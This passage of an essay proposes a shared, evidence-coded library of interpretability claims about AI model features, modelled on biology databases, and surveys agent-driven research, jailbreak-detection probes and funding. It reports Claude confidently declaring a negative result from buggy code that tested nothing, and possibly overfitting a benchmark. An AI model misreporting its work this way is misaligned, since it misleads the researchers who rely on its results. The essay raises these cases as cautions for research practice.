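Lindsey and colleagues compare the study of AI models to biology because a model's mechanisms, like an organism's, emerge without anyone programming them. Biologists can't prove their database entries either, but they have built on shared databases for decades.

UniProt, the main public database of proteins, gives every entry a permanent accession number. The human protein p53 is P04637, and would keep that number even if biologists renamed it. When curators merge two entries, they keep the old number as a secondary one, so old citations still lead to the merged entry. The protein's sequence has its own version number, so readers can tell a correction to the sequence from a change to its description. A feature catalog could treat its dictionaries and labels in the same way.

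The Gene Ontology, a project that describes what genes do in a standard vocabulary, attaches an evidence code to each statement. Several of the codes have a fairly close equivalent for latents:

| Code | Meaning | Equivalent for a latent |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Inferred from direct assay | Someone measured when the latent is active on new text |
| IMP | Inferred from mutant phenotype | Someone changed the latent and the output changed |
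| ISS | Inferred from sequence or structural similarity | Someone tested a closely matching latent in another dictionary |
| IEA | Inferred from electronic annotation | A language model wrote the label and nobody reviewed it |
| ND | No biological data available | Someone looked for evidence and found none |

The codes identify the type of evidence but don't rate its quality. This would be a sensible rule for latents too, since a careful reading test can be worth more than a sloppy intervention. When curators infer a gene's function from similarity, they also record the gene or protein they compared it with, so the dependency is documented. They can also record that a gene does *not* have a function people might expect, much like the "known failures" field.

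Biology also shows that unreviewed database entries can contain many errors. In 2009 Alexandra Schnoes and colleagues checked the recorded functions of 37 families of enzymes. In Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the larger databases that relied on automatic descriptions, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across six broad groups of enzymes. Fewer than 1% of UniProt's entries are in the reviewed part, yet biologists find the whole database useful because they can see whether an entry has been reviewed.

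But a protein is easier to number than a latent. Two laboratories that sequence the same protein should get the same result, whereas two SAEs trained from different seeds can contain quite different latents. A neuron in a published model is more like a protein in this respect.

### What AI agents already do

Agents are a good reason to build better records now. They can run many more experiments than people, and the developers of the main tools are already designing for them.

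Larson is working on a tool in which Claude drafts the adapter that TransformerLens needs for a new architecture, given the architecture's Hugging Face name. Larson hopes to automate the whole job eventually. The job suits an agent well because checking that the adapter's logits match Hugging Face's is a clear test of the result.

Lin expects researchers to use Neuronpedia's interp-engine through agents, and says adding "use the interp-engine.org library" to a prompt should be enough. Goodfire's *You and your research agent* describes a more basic obstacle, which is that most agents run each experiment as a complete script. If a script takes several minutes to load a large model and then hits a trivial error, the agent has to start again. People avoid this by working in notebooks, which keep the model in memory while they fix and rerun one step. Goodfire built a system that lets its agents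 work in notebooks too.

The most detailed account of an agent improving the tools themselves is Chanin's post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026). Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with artificial features, and left it running overnight. In each round, Claude came up with an idea, trained an SAE in about 20 minutes and wrote a report. By morning, the F1 score for matching the true features had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, the same score as classifiers trained on the correct answers.

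One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that Claude found by itself and Chanin had never heard of. An ordinary SAE encoder estimates the amount of each direction in one step. The paper's method, LISTA, compares the estimate with the activation and then corrects the estimate.

For example, let two of the dictionary's directions be $d_1 = (1,1,1)$ and $d_2 = (1,-1,-1)$, and let the encoder estimate the amount of each direction as its dot product with the input, divided by 3. The sum $2d_1 + d_2$ is $(3,1,1)$, but the encoder's first estimate is 1.67 of $d_1$ and 0.33 of $d_2$, which add up to $(2, 1.33, 1.33)$. The difference is $(1, -0.33, -0.33)$. Encoding this difference gives another 0.11 of $d_1$ and 0.56 of $d_2$, so the corrected amounts are 1.78 and 0.89, much closer to the true amounts of 2 and 1. Claude's version makes smaller corrections and combines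 this method with a more modern type of SAE.

Claude also made mistakes that would matter in a shared library. In one round, a bug meant its code tested nothing, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. If it had published this as a negative result, later agents might have avoided a good idea. An entry therefore needs to include the conclusion and a link to the code and raw output.

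The improvements may not help with real language models. At its original setting, the LISTA method seemed to break SAEs trained on these models, and with gentler corrections Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. Testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000. Chanin also suspects that Claude tailored its changes too closely to this one benchmark.

Commenters raised the related problem that an agent can try so many ideas that some will succeed by luck. Chanin's audit of real SAE benchmarks found that label scores vary across repeated tests with a standard deviation of about 0.004. With that much variation, if an agent makes 100 changes that have no effect, the best of them will typically look about 0.010 better than the original. A record should therefore include the number of attempts an agent made, and someone should repeat the winning experiment on new data.

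Agents will probably get better at this work. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, models with higher general ability mostly did better at finding latents, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The agents had no internet access, so each had to search the dictionary from scratch. With a library of tested claims, they could have started from the candidates earlier agents had found and their reasons for rejecting others. They would still need to check what they read, because even one agent's results can vary between runs. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for how strongly its chosen latents responded to the concept had a standard deviation of about 15 points over three runs.

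### Models that go out of date

Records can lose value when people move on to newer models. Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, and by August 2026 interp-engine supported Gemma 4. A label for a Gemma 2 latent doesn't apply to Gemma 3 or Gemma 4, and training dictionaries for a new generation is expensive.

But researchers use old models for longer than the public does. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2026 Gerasimov and colleagues used it to study unstable latents, while Chen used it to test label scores. Like the fruit fly in genetics, a small model that many people have studied can be useful because each new experiment can draw on earlier ones.

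Some records may also carry over from a model to its fine-tuned versions. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned. A record for a neuron in the original model would then be a good starting hypothesis for the fine-tuned versions, although researchers would have to test it again in each one.

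### What if latents are the wrong unit?

A more serious risk is that researchers will stop using the units that a library describes. In 2025 Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE latents help detect users with harmful intentions. They trained detectors on a Gemma 2 chat model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on different requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training).

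They compared the latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap to the probe. The probe also did worse when applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

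The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool. The latents had helped in one way, by exposing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples that a detector could have exploited. The same company released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. The experiment is still a warning for catalogs, because if no latent represents harmful intent, better records of the existing latents won't supply one.

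Neurons are the main alternative to features. Cammarata argues that researchers can now study networks directly and "run experiments at agentic scale" on their neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained a version with a more modern architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were.

The essay drew both praise and skepticism. According to newsroomamerica.com (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals.

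Later work strengthened the case for neurons. Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons. To test a description, they switched the neuron off, then filled in its strong activations with values that a judge model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that filling in those activations could have repaired. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. They also found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

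If neurons replace latents, the records will be simpler because they won't need a dictionary or its hash, though they will still need claims, evidence and links to other claims. Goodfire's public neuron atlas could be a good place to start.

Natural language autoencoders would be a bigger change because they have no numbered units. Lin and Chanin explain that each one is a pair of models. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text probably contains much of the original's information. But the first model can also describe thoughts that the model being studied didn't have.

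The units on Neuronpedia have already become more varied. On its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia announced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, a viewer for attention heads in June, and the Jacobian lens in July. The lens, which Anthropic developed, uses one fixed matrix per layer to read out the concepts that an activation represents. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described in *Circuits Updates* an improved version that leaves out some of the noisy data used to compute the original matrices. Anyone who reports a reading from one of these lenses should therefore say which version produced it.

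In 2023, Mathlib's contributors finished moving the whole library from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was not compatible with the old version. A program could translate much of the code because both versions state their theorems exactly. Moving a claim from latents to neurons would be much harder. When Lin and Chanin used a natural language autoencoder to turn ordinary labels into activations, the results almost never matched the latents' directions, though they suspect an error in the approach.

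A library could reduce this risk by favoring claims about models over claims about latents. For example, the claim "Gemma 2 2B represents Texas while it completes the Dallas prompt" could have evidence from latents, neurons and a probe. If researchers stopped using latents, this claim would still have the evidence from neurons and the probe. C-417 would lose most of its value because it is about a single latent.

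### Pragmatic and ambitious researchers

Interpretability researchers also disagree about what their work is for, which affects what they would want from a library. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team, describes the team's move away from seeking complete explanations of networks. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on practical test tasks.

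*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that a mechanistic explanation can make it much easier to see what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that researchers can't easily pursue both this goal and practical usefulness at once. Methods that look inside a model take extra work, but the pragmatic approach compares them with easier methods that don't. Researchers then keep whatever work passes the practical test, even if it doesn't add to anyone's understanding.

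Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into interpretable parts, but it too now gives more attention to practical research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can rely less on reading what a model writes. Another is the need to investigate real cases of bad behavior, including cyberattacks on real systems, and to explain the causes to the public.

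The ambitious approach needs a large library more than the pragmatic one does, because a full explanation of a network would have too many parts for one group to work out alone. A pragmatic researcher who finds that a probe works better than a latent has little use for millions of latent records. But the investigations Lindsey describes depend on claims about what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and outsiders will have good reason to ask for the evidence. So a small library of claims about important behaviors could be useful to both groups, while a complete catalog of latents would mainly help the ambitious one.

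### Are shared tools still necessary?

AI agents may make some shared tools redundant, because an agent can write a program for one experiment in minutes and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. Lin and colleagues describe several small volunteer projects, such as Davide Zani's InterpKit, which can steer a Hugging Face model with a single command, and Melissa Wessel's website for comparing two Neuronpedia latents side by side.

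But writing a tool now takes much less work than checking it. When Lin's team validated interp-engine, it found errors even in other shared programs. If every researcher had a private tool, each one would need the same checks, and mistakes would be harder to find because fewer people would use the same code. Wessel's site also works only because Neuronpedia gives every latent an address and stores its records in a standard form. So tools that are easy to write make the shared data and standards more useful, even if they replace some of the shared programs.

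A library of claims would face the same problem as the AI-written Lean libraries, since agents could add entries faster than people could read them. Lin and Chanin already ask volunteers not to simply give a task to an AI and send back the result. A reasonable rule would let anyone submit a claim with the code that produced it. A program would rerun the code, as people or other agents already do for whole papers with replication programs. Human reviewers would focus on the claims that many others depend on.

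### Who pays for the tools?

The tools depend on a few people and fairly small sums. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens. A supporter on Manifund, a site that raises money for charitable projects, wrote that more than 500 public code repositories relied on it by 2025. Bryce Meyer, then its maintainer, asked on the site for $10,000 to work on the new version for two months, and another $3,000 for an assistant. $30,000 in total would have kept the project going for the rest of 2025. Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer later reported full funding through the end of the year. In February 2026, Larson took over as main maintainer because Meyer needed to step back.

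Decode, which runs Neuronpedia and SAELens, collects donations through another organization, Ashgro, and relies on outside groups for most of its dictionaries. UniProt, in contrast, has long-term support from European, Swiss and American public institutions, which is partly why people trust its accession numbers to last.

A first version of the claims library could be small enough for the existing organizations to run. It might contain a few hundred claims from widely cited papers, each with hashes, evidence and links to other claims, and Neuronpedia could show them on its current pages. The software would cost little now that agents can write most of it. Most of the money would have to go to people who review claims and merge duplicates, and to storing the models and dictionaries for years after researchers move on to newer ones.
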